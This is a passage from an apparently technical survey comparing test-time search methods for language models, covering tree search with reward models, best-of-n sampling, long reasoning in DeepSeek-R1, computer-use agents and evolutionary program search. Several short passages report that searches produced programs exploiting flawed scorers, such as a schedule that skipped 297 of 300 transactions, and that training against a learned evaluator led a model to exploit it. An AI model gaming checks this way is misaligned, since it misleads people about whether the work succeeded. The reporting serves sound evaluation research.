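They also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them unaided. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. In the third and fourth it remained better than best-of-n, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. By choosing the method and its settings separately for each group, they could match best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation needed to estimate how hard each problem was.

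### How a search loses every correct path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked more closely at why the advantage disappears. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on mathematics problems and ran a beam search over solution steps, using either a value model or a process reward model as the evaluator. The search generated eight candidates for each partial solution it kept. They counted the problems for which at least one finished solution was correct, and compared this with the count from an equal number of independent samples.

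With a process reward model on GSM8K, tree search led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It had lost that lead by 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind at 32. With a value model on MATH, independent sampling overtook tree search at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32.

The search's early lead looks larger than it would if both methods generated the same amount of text. A search that finishes one solution writes eight candidates for every step, so it generates about as much text as eight independent samples, and best-of-8 with the same evaluator would be a fairer comparison. The later deficit is more striking because the search fell behind while generating roughly eight times as much text. However, counting a problem as solved if any solution is right favours independent sampling, because its 32 solutions are more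 varied. In ordinary use, something must still pick the right one. The measure is appropriate where a reliable checker can do this, as with formal proofs.

The search falls behind because it can permanently discard every path that leads to a right answer. Suppose each step has a 97% chance of keeping at least one good partial solution. The chance that one is still left is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, after ten steps and about 40% after thirty. With independent samples, an error in one does not affect the others. If each is right with probability 0.1, at least one of 32 is right about 97% of the time. The solutions that survive a search may also descend from a few early steps, so one misjudgement at that stage can affect all 32 finished solutions.

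To find out how often this happened, Yu, Li and Wang tested whether each partial solution could still succeed by having the model complete it several times. They attributed between 77% and 89% of the failures in searches guided by the value model to selection, meaning that the model had produced viable partial solutions but the evaluator had ranked them too low. Like automatically generated step labels, this test can misjudge individual steps. When the first selection of a search had more candidates to choose from, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the evaluator was barely better at keeping one and sometimes worse.

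Such mistakes are more likely on harder problems because fewer candidates are viable. Suppose the search keeps eight of 64 candidates. If 32 are viable, it loses them all only if eight bad candidates outscore all 32, but if only one is viable, eight bad candidates need only outscore that one. The next table shows the difference between the search and independent sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest.

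| Evaluator and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

This is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that large searches did most harm on easy problems, because they measured the accuracy of the single answer chosen at the end. On an easy problem most samples are already right, so selection can add little and an evaluator's errors can only lower accuracy. The other measure favours independent sampling on hard problems because it counts occasional correct samples even if no evaluator would have picked them out. The two measures coincide when there is only one solution per problem,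 and in that setting Yu, Li and Wang also saw the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty.

Two simple changes made individual selections more reliable. The first was to choose candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, so that an underrated path has some chance of surviving. This raised the share of selections that kept a viable path by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K, and by up to 11.8 points on MATH problems at a difficulty level excluded from training. The second was to finish each partial solution once and have the same evaluator score the completed text instead. This raised the share by 1.7 to 6.0 points, which suggests that complete solutions are easier to judge, but it requires generating a full completion for every candidate. Yu, Li and Wang measured these gains at single selection stages, so they do not show how much a whole search would improve.

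### Trusting scores for unfinished work

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) made a broader comparison and found no benefit from tree search over best-of-n, even though tree search used more computation. The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model developed for it. Accuracy was averaged over 23 sets of mathematics questions, including GSM8K, MATH and the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition.

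| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, best version | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

The model solved 79.8% of the problems at least once in eight samples, so there was room for a better method of choosing among them. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more tokens. Best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, completed far fewer solutions than the others. It is unclear whether any of the methods would have improved with a much larger budget, because best-of-n used only eight samples.

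Greedy search keeps just the highest-scoring step each time, so it is the right method if the step scores are accurate. Cinquin and colleagues also built a more careful version, which decides for itself how many candidates to sample. If m is the best score so far, f the unknown score of the next candidate and c the cost of sampling it, the program continues as long as

E[max(0, f − m)] > c.

The left side is the expected improvement. If new scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be (1 − m)²/2, and with c = 0.05 the program would stop once it had a step scoring above about 0.68. In practice, the program estimates the distribution of scores from the candidates it has seen. This version reached 70.5% with a constant cost and 71.4% with a cost that changed during the search, both significantly below best-of-8. Searching more thoroughly for high-scoring steps therefore did not produce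 better solutions.

The evaluator's scores predicted the correctness of the final answer less well early in a solution, with a correlation of about 0.37 ten steps before the end and about 0.5 near the end. The correlation was also lower on question sets unlike those used to train the evaluator. Cinquin and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluator assigns credit to individual steps badly. Some of the decline is unavoidable, though. If a partial solution will succeed half the time, even a perfect value model can only give it a score of 0.5, because the outcome depends on which completion the generator writes. Such a model would still be useful for choosing between branches. The methods that relied most heavily on the scores at every step did worse than best-of-8, while MCTS, which here used only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best among the tree searches. These results are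 stronger evidence against the scores than the decline in correlation.

The study covers a single pairing of generator and evaluator, so a better evaluator might reverse its result. *Beyond the Frontier*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to limit the damage from a poor evaluator by keeping old partial solutions available. An ordinary beam search chooses only among the newest candidates. *Beyond the Frontier* adds the earlier ones to the pool, divides it into random groups and keeps the highest-scoring candidates from each. An older partial solution can then be kept if its group contains no overrated candidate. On several mathematics benchmarks, this gave higher accuracy than other methods guided by process reward models for the same number of tokens. Returning to earlier work makes the search less vulnerable to a single bad score, but the search still relies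 on the same evaluator to choose what to return to.

### When the selection rule is at fault

A search can also make poor use of a reasonable evaluator. Ugadiarov and colleagues followed Feng and colleagues' design, with Llama2-7B as the generator and a value model trained on its attempts. They compared AlphaZero's selection rule with their own method, ReSCALE. They raised the budget by allowing more rounds of search and making the tree wider and deeper. The table gives average accuracy over several settings at each budget.

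| Task and budget | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero's rule | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, small | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, medium | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, large | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With AlphaZero's rule, accuracy fell on both tasks at the largest budget, a decline that Ugadiarov and colleagues liken to lookahead pathology in games. In searches that ended in wrong answers, they found that most visits had gone to a few branches, and that larger budgets made this imbalance worse. Because the program tended to choose the most visited branch, it missed alternatives that might have been better.

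ReSCALE replaces this rule at the root of the tree with Sequential Halving, a knockout contest with a fixed budget. In the example that Ugadiarov and colleagues give, there are eight possible next steps and 24 simulations, where a simulation is one round of tree search. Reducing eight steps to one by halving takes three rounds, so each round receives eight simulations:

1. All eight steps receive one simulation each, and the program eliminates the four with the lowest scores.
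2. The remaining four receive two simulations each, and the program eliminates two.
3. The last two receive four simulations each, and the program takes the better one.

Both finalists have then had seven simulations, so neither can win merely because the search visited it more early on. AlphaZero's rule was designed to give most visits to good moves during the search, but here only the final choice matters, so a visit to a bad branch is useful if it helps rule that branch out.

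Steps are kept or eliminated according to a score with three terms: the logarithm of the model's probability for the step, random noise so that the search doesn't always start with the most probable steps, and the estimated value multiplied by a large factor. In the example, this factor is 51 after the first round, so a step whose value is 0.1 higher gains 5.1 points, the same gain as being about 160 (e^5.1) times as probable. The selection therefore still depends heavily on the value model, and a correct step that gets a poor estimate in its only simulation is eliminated after the first round.

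In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when the researchers replaced Sequential Halving with AlphaZero's selection rule, and by 1.7 points when they removed the noise. The value model was the same throughout, so the better selection rule prevented a loss of accuracy that might otherwise have been blamed on the evaluator.

Best-of-32 with the same value model scored 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens, and 54.1% on the Game of 24 with about 2,500. Tree search scored higher on GSM8K even at the small budget, where it used fewer tokens, and scored 30 points higher on the Game of 24 with a similar number of tokens. This is the strongest result for tree search among the comparisons with small models. But Ugadiarov and colleagues tried only one value of n, did not include majority voting, and drew the samples at a higher temperature,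 meaning with more randomness, than the attempts they had used to train the value model.

The tree search may also have had a more accurate way to score finished answers. It used the task's reward, while best-of-32 used the value model's estimates. For the Game of 24, that reward could be an exact check of the arithmetic, in which case only the tree search had a reliable way to identify correct solutions.

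Tuning can also make a large difference. At the small budget on the Game of 24, AlphaZero's rule averaged 74.4% across settings, but its best setting reached 86.7%, higher than the best setting of either method at the large budget. Comparing only the best settings would therefore have shown no benefit from searching more.

### Search inside one long output

Developers have meanwhile found another way to get models to explore. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model of that name, describes how training can produce this behaviour without a tree. For each question, the model wrote 16 complete outputs and a program checked the final answers. The training then compared each output with the rest of its group, using the quantity

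A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If four of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, A is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes outputs with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Although DeepSeek did not reward the model for checking its work or prescribe how it should reason, its outputs grew longer during training and began to include rechecks of earlier steps and attempts at alternatives. The first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

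An output of this kind can contain a whole search. The model can try an approach, reach a contradiction, and restart from an earlier line. The same model generates and evaluates the steps, and training improves both abilities together by rewarding correct answers. Failed attempts remain in the text, so the model can use what it found in them. It can also use more tokens on harder problems. In mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

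Independent sampling from an older model does not match R1's accuracy. On the same contest problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. Sixteen samples from GPT-4o take about 11,400 tokens, but DeepSeek found that a majority vote among them brought minimal improvement. The two models were trained differently, so the gap does not measure the value of backtracking alone. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as R1, without this kind of reasoning. It solved 39.2% of the AIME problems, and R1 solved 79.8%.

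*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) offers some evidence that the exploration itself matters. The researchers reconstructed the tree of moves that models considered while playing a game. Models with larger trees won more often, and this held within families of related models. The open model GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more when set to high rather than medium reasoning effort. The paper calls this causal evidence that search drives the gain. The setting changes only the amount of reasoning, but longer reasoning may also improve play in other ways, such as more careful evaluation of each position.

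DeepSeek had tried tree search and process reward models first, and its reasons for dropping them became widely known. Its process reward models had three problems: general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and training against a learned evaluator leads the model to exploit it. Monte Carlo tree search was difficult because text offers exponentially more continuations than a chess position offers moves. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model that could judge small steps, which proved hard to train. DeepSeek could not reproduce the cycle in which AlphaGo improved by repeatedly training on its own searches.

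These reasons apply more to training than to using a finished model. DeepSeek wrote that process reward models are good at reranking answers and can help guide a search, and that MCTS can improve results when used with a value model trained in advance. It also warned that its failures do not mean the methods cannot work.

Independent sampling is still useful when a model reasons at length. R1 could still follow a wrong line of reasoning to the end. Majority voting raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 79.8% to 86.7%, and it solved 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts.

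### Tests with newer models

Experiments on Mistral 7B, Llama2-7B or Qwen2.5-Math-7B cannot show how much an outside search would add to a model that already backtracks. Some of the gains probably came from giving the generator an ability it lacked, and newer models would need this help less. The losses may not carry over either, because the evaluators were also small, and Yu, Li and Wang did not test whether larger ones would help. In long reasoning, a model may also recover from a wrong step, so an evaluator that rightly marks the step as wrong could make the search discard a path that would have succeeded.

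Choosing better among sampled attempts can still improve results. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing five attempts instead of one on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raises the share of tasks solved at least once by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. The paper's own experiments used two smaller recent models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, as both generator and evaluator, and measured cost as the price of all the tokens the models read and wrote.

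The SCORPIO method shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups and has the model score the candidates in each group together. It repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's scores. With 128 candidates in groups of four, one round takes 32 calls instead of 128. For choosing among complete answers to mathematics problems and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest rival method's, and it matched the rival's best for 17% to 41% less money. On programming problems, the methods did about equally well.

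The scoring method raised accuracy on programming problems by 10 points over the strongest earlier method when both were used to score partial solutions in a tree search. This is encouraging for tree search with newer models, and it fits the evidence from small models that the evaluator limits the results. But the experiment only compares scoring methods within a tree search, so it does not show that tree search would beat 128 independent samples using the same amount of compute.

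Buvanesh and colleagues also explain why more evaluation eventually stops helping. Take a correct and an incorrect solution, and let p be the probability that the evaluator scores the incorrect one at least as high. This error rate splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

They call the first part squared bias and the second variance. As with a judge's repeated votes, averaging more scores reduces the variance, but where p is above one half it makes the evaluator more consistently wrong. In their experiments, variance generally fell as they used more computation for scoring, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that with enough computation, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Even with SCORPIO, the accuracy of the chosen answer averaged 14.3 points below the share of problems solved at least once in 128 samples.

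### Agents that operate computers

Unfinished work is hardest to judge when the model is an agent, which acts on a computer through a long series of commands or clicks. A tree search must save the machine's state and restore it to try another action. The argument for doing this is that each full attempt takes a lot of computation. *Agent Alpha* (2026) argues that independent attempts share no information, so each may repeat the same early work, and that methods that only compare several actions at each step tend to get stuck in loops. It uses MCTS over the agent's actions to address both problems.

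*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) favours running several complete attempts and selecting the best, because attempts by imperfect agents often succeed on different tasks. According to the paper, the bottleneck is again the evaluator, because the record of a long attempt contains many screenshots and actions, most of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeded.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest form of guided search in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. One model proposed several actions at each turn, and a second, without special training, chose which to carry out. On long command-line tasks, this improved accuracy by 5% to 10% and made repeated attempts more consistent. The agents also followed instructions better and did more testing and debugging. Proposing N actions at every turn generates about N times as much text, so the comparison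 at equal compute would be with N complete attempts and a good method of choosing among them.

In *Probe-and-Resume*, Xu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a full tree search, a version of MCTS, on command-line tasks. An evaluator, which they call a critic, chose which branches to extend. The search did not significantly improve the success rate, and the critic ranked continuations of half-finished tasks only modestly better than chance.

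Xu and colleagues identify two causes. The agent's record shows only part of the computer's state, so the critic may lack information such as whether a program is still running in the background. A half-finished task also gives limited evidence of how it will end. The second cause seems to matter more at this stage, because giving the critic access to the computer helped little.

The critic is called only when the agent reports that it has finished. It receives copies of the computer's original and current states, where it can run even destructive commands without affecting the real task. If it rejects the work, the agent resumes from where it stopped. Waiting until then gives up the main promise of tree search, which is to abandon bad attempts early, but gives the critic more to check.

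Some of the missing evidence may exist inside the model. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on an agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. The classifiers could predict from the first round of interaction whether the attempt would fail, while evaluators given only the agent's behaviour did barely better than chance. The classifiers can save money by stopping hopeless attempts. It is less certain that they could guide a tree search, because a classifier can predict failure by recognising a hard task, whereas tree search requires judging which of two actions on the same task is better.

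The agent can also direct the search itself. *TreeFlex* (2026) stores earlier states as the nodes of a tree, each with a summary written by the model, and the model chooses which one to continue from. In training, the model receives a single reward for the outcome of the whole search. Choosing an earlier state resembles backtracking in a long chain of reasoning, but the agent can return to an actual state of the computer, and the entire history does not have to fit in a single text.

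Developers can also do without a critic by checking intermediate results with code. In *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a planning agent read each task and the program that would judge the final result, then proposed intermediate goals that code could check. When an attempt passed one of these checks, the system saved the computer's state and started several continuations from it. The researchers used this method to collect successful examples for training, where the judging program was available in advance. A new task from a user would usually have no such program, so the user would have to write one or rely on a learned evaluator.

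## Search judged by tests, program scorers and proof checkers

A search can also evaluate its candidates by running them or checking them formally, instead of using a model to estimate their quality. Language models combined with such evaluators have produced new mathematical constructions and machine-checked proofs. But tests and scoring programs accept some wrong outputs too, and searching for longer does not filter these out.

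### Retrying until the tests pass

The simplest such search draws answers from the model until one passes the tests, and returns that one. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being correct and passing, and a probability f of being wrong but passing. The search stops at attempt k with a correct answer with probability (1 − p − f)^(k−1) · p. Adding this up over all k gives

p / (p + f).

If 30% of attempts are correct and 10% are wrong but pass, 0.3/0.4 = 75% of accepted answers are correct. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance that the search accepts an answer from 40% to 99.4%, but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will therefore stay ahead however often the weaker one retries.

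Better tests raise the ceiling. Extra tests that caught four fifths of the wrong programs that now pass would cut f to 2%, and 94% of accepted answers would be correct. One can also collect many passing programs and compare their outputs on new inputs. Correct programs agree with each other, so a vote would usually find the right behaviour in this example, but it would fail on a problem where most passing programs share the same mistake.

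When a search retries a single problem independently against a fixed test, accuracy levels off, whereas over-optimisation would make it fall. Over a mixed set of problems, more retries can still do harm. Suppose that on half the problems 90% of attempts are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, while on the other half 2% are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. With one attempt per problem, the search solves 46% of the problems, and 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. With unlimited attempts it solves 66%, but 34% of accepted answers are wrong, because it eventually accepts an answer to every hard problem. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts.

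Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the evaluator and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the true score. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 per task for MBPP+.

Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had more false positives, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs failed the larger test suite. The relationship was close to linear across GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 models and Cohere's Command models. Several models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. For example, one program meant to return the positive numbers in a list converted decimals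 to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

The researchers then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty between 0 and 8, and ignored the computation used. The best number of attempts was often below 10. At a penalty of 4 it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, and at high enough penalties it was zero. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the pattern in the example above, where models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts and later attempts go to hard tasks, on which a pass is more likely to be false. The best number varied a great deal between models. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many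 more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

The numbers come from old models and easy tasks, but the ceiling applies to any generator and any fixed pass-or-fail test. These experiments also used tests written by people. In ordinary use, the model often has to write the tests, and they may miss the same cases as its programs.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

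In mathematics, the usual check only compares the final answer with an answer key. A match is weak evidence of correct reasoning when the search is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers were right. The readers counted a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misused a rule, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models generated the solutions, using best-of-n, a vote weighted by reward-model scores, and two kinds of tree search. Ninety of the problems came from the AIME, and 100 each came from MATH and an olympiad-level benchmark.

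Accuracy generally rose with more search, both with and without the readers' verdicts taken into account, but the gap between the two measures did not close. False positives were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in general models than in models trained for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical errors. GPT-4o was poor at spotting these flaws, so having it check the reasoning would not have solved the problem.

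The share of problems solved at least once fell most, because one lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as solved. Brown and colleagues' figure of 98.44% for 10,000 samples therefore probably overstates how often the model could produce a valid solution. This matters to someone who wants a proof or plans to train another model on the solutions, but not to someone who needs only the numerical answer. The study did not include models that reason at length, and its standard was strict, since a solution with no false statements could still fail for leaving out a step.

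### Scores that measure the goal itself

For some mathematical problems, a program can compute the true score exactly. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n numbers from {0, 1, 2}, in which no three different vectors add up to zero when the arithmetic wraps around at 3. The aim is to find the largest one. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden trio, so a computer can check a set of 512 vectors almost instantly by going through its 130,816 pairs. This check settles whether the set is valid, whatever method produced it.

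Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used this property in FunSearch, an evolutionary search developed at Google DeepMind. The user supplies the scoring program and a skeleton, which here adds vectors one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. It works as follows:

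1. The program picks two earlier functions from the pool, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in the prompt in order of score.
2. The model writes the next version.
3. The scoring program runs it and, if the output is valid, adds it to the pool.
4. Every four hours the program discards the worse half of several separate pools, called islands, and restarts each from a top function in a surviving one.

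After around a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found it. The low success rate means the search needs more computation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result, because the evaluator is exact and one valid construction proves that a set of that size exists. If a learned evaluator had picked the best of the 140 runs, the low rate would have been a reason to doubt the result.

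FunSearch also raised the lower bound on a constant that describes how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2202 (the known upper bound is 2.756). Most of that gain came after the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets.

FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A rule's score is only an estimate, because it comes from a sample of packing problems that the rule could fit too closely. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested the rules on separate data. On problems of the size used in the search, the common "best fit" rule used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more. On the largest problems in the same benchmark, best fit used 4.94% more and FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more.

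AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, edits whole files of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it benefits from stronger language models. It usually evolves programs that search for a construction. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so a single call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

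In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several and fell short on others. They think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours. On one simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars.

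Some of the successes depended on hints. One problem was to make a certain set of points in a q-by-q grid as small as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out only about q·log q of the q² points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, it found constructions that did so. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system always did much better when used by an expert on the problem. They also had to guard against loopholes, such as a scorer that tested a condition like positivity only at selected points.

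In a related family of problems, the Zarankiewicz number for a grid of m rows and n columns is the largest number of ones the grid can hold without three rows and three columns whose nine crossings are all ones. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, tried 51 grid sizes with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, for under $30 each. Of the 44 sizes whose number was unknown, they settled three by finding a grid that reached the known upper limit, and gave lower bounds for the other 41. The search reached the known number for only four of the remaining seven sizes, so some of the 41 bounds are probably too low. As far as Bhan and colleagues know, these are the first explicit bounds for those sizes, so there was no earlier record to beat.

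### What evolution adds to sampling

These discoveries show that evolutionary search works, but not that it works because of the evolution. To show that, as with tree search, it would have to beat independent sampling given the same resources.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and used scores only to choose the final program. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results.

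How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and in one of three without the hints. AlphaEvolve did clearly better on one problem, finding 593 spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, while the two simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap does not show that its search rule is better.

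The most thorough comparison is *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026). They replayed the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each run used GPT-5 mini to propose 200 candidate programs. For independent sampling, they drew 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

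Most papers compare methods by the number of proposals. Oved and colleagues found that an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7. Evolution uses more tokens mainly because its prompts contain the program to be edited and part of the pool, and both grow during the run. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

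They then compared the best scores at equal token counts, after removing programs that had not done the task. The table gives evolution's score divided by independent sampling's score, as a range over the three methods. In the Heilbronn problem, the program places points in a triangle to maximise the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Invalid programs the scorer accepted |
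|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | None found |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | None found |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions |
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | Plans that misstated their price or sent nothing |
| PRISM (serving a language model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Servers that answered 2% of requests |

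With equal tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method and narrowly lost one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues suggest that the Heilbronn problem allows a long series of small improvements, so editing a good program keeps raising its score.

The paper attributes the usual margin largely to comparing methods by proposals rather than tokens, but in its own results that choice has a smaller effect. With the invalid programs removed, 11 of the 15 margins were already 5% or less at equal proposals. Switching to equal tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Six times as many samples made little difference because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving.

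Auditing for invalid programs changed the results more. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction was included. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each of three workloads of 100 and skipped the other 297. Removing such programs reduced the ratio to 1.02. Counting tokens could not have exposed this problem, because the ratio was 5.06 by either measure.

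The group's earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), shows why others could easily miss such a flaw. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on this task contained the trick, so a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 40% chance in ten. Once the trick appeared in a run, it spread, because evolutionary search builds on its high-scoring programs. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates earned the same score.

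*Evolution or Illusion?* also found that the ranking of evolutionary methods depends on the budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one run and the best with forty. Published rankings are often based on one to three runs, so many may be unreliable.

Several limits apply to the comparison at equal tokens:

- It covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' proposals, because the pool of independent samples was too small to match the rest. Sampling had nearly levelled off by then, while evolution was still improving, so larger budgets would probably favour evolution more.
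- It counts all tokens equally. Evolution's extra tokens are mostly in the prompt, and providers usually charge less for those than for generated text, so the difference in money is probably smaller than sixfold.
- A small percentage can be a large difference. On circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest total radius, a 4% shortfall means a score of about 2.53 instead of 2.636. Recent records on that problem differ by about 0.0001.
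- The margins depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 they were similar on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, and by 30% on average over the three tasks that are not mathematical.

If evolution helps on some tasks, a very simple form may be enough. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps only the best program so far. In each round the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. On circle packing this clearly beat repeated sampling from the original program. With a 20-billion-parameter model and 14 rounds of 512 edits, it scored 2.635983, a record among published methods, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it did no better than the alternatives and stayed below AlphaEvolve's result.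 The comparison gave each method three runs and the same number of programs, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

Beck and colleagues also tried training the model's weights during the search. This often raised the average score but lowered the best one, and only the best one matters when the aim is a new record. They had to add checks to their scorers after the search produced programs that exploited flaws in them. Another weakness is that their method never rescores the current best program, so it can keep one that scored well by luck. This does no harm when the evaluator is exact, as in circle packing, where anyone can measure the result. But when scheduling programs are tested on random workloads, the search could keep a mediocre program that happened to be tested on easy ones.

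### Proof search in Lean

A proof is either complete or not, so a graded score is rarely available. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. Provers based on language models instead use the proof checker's intermediate states as guidance.

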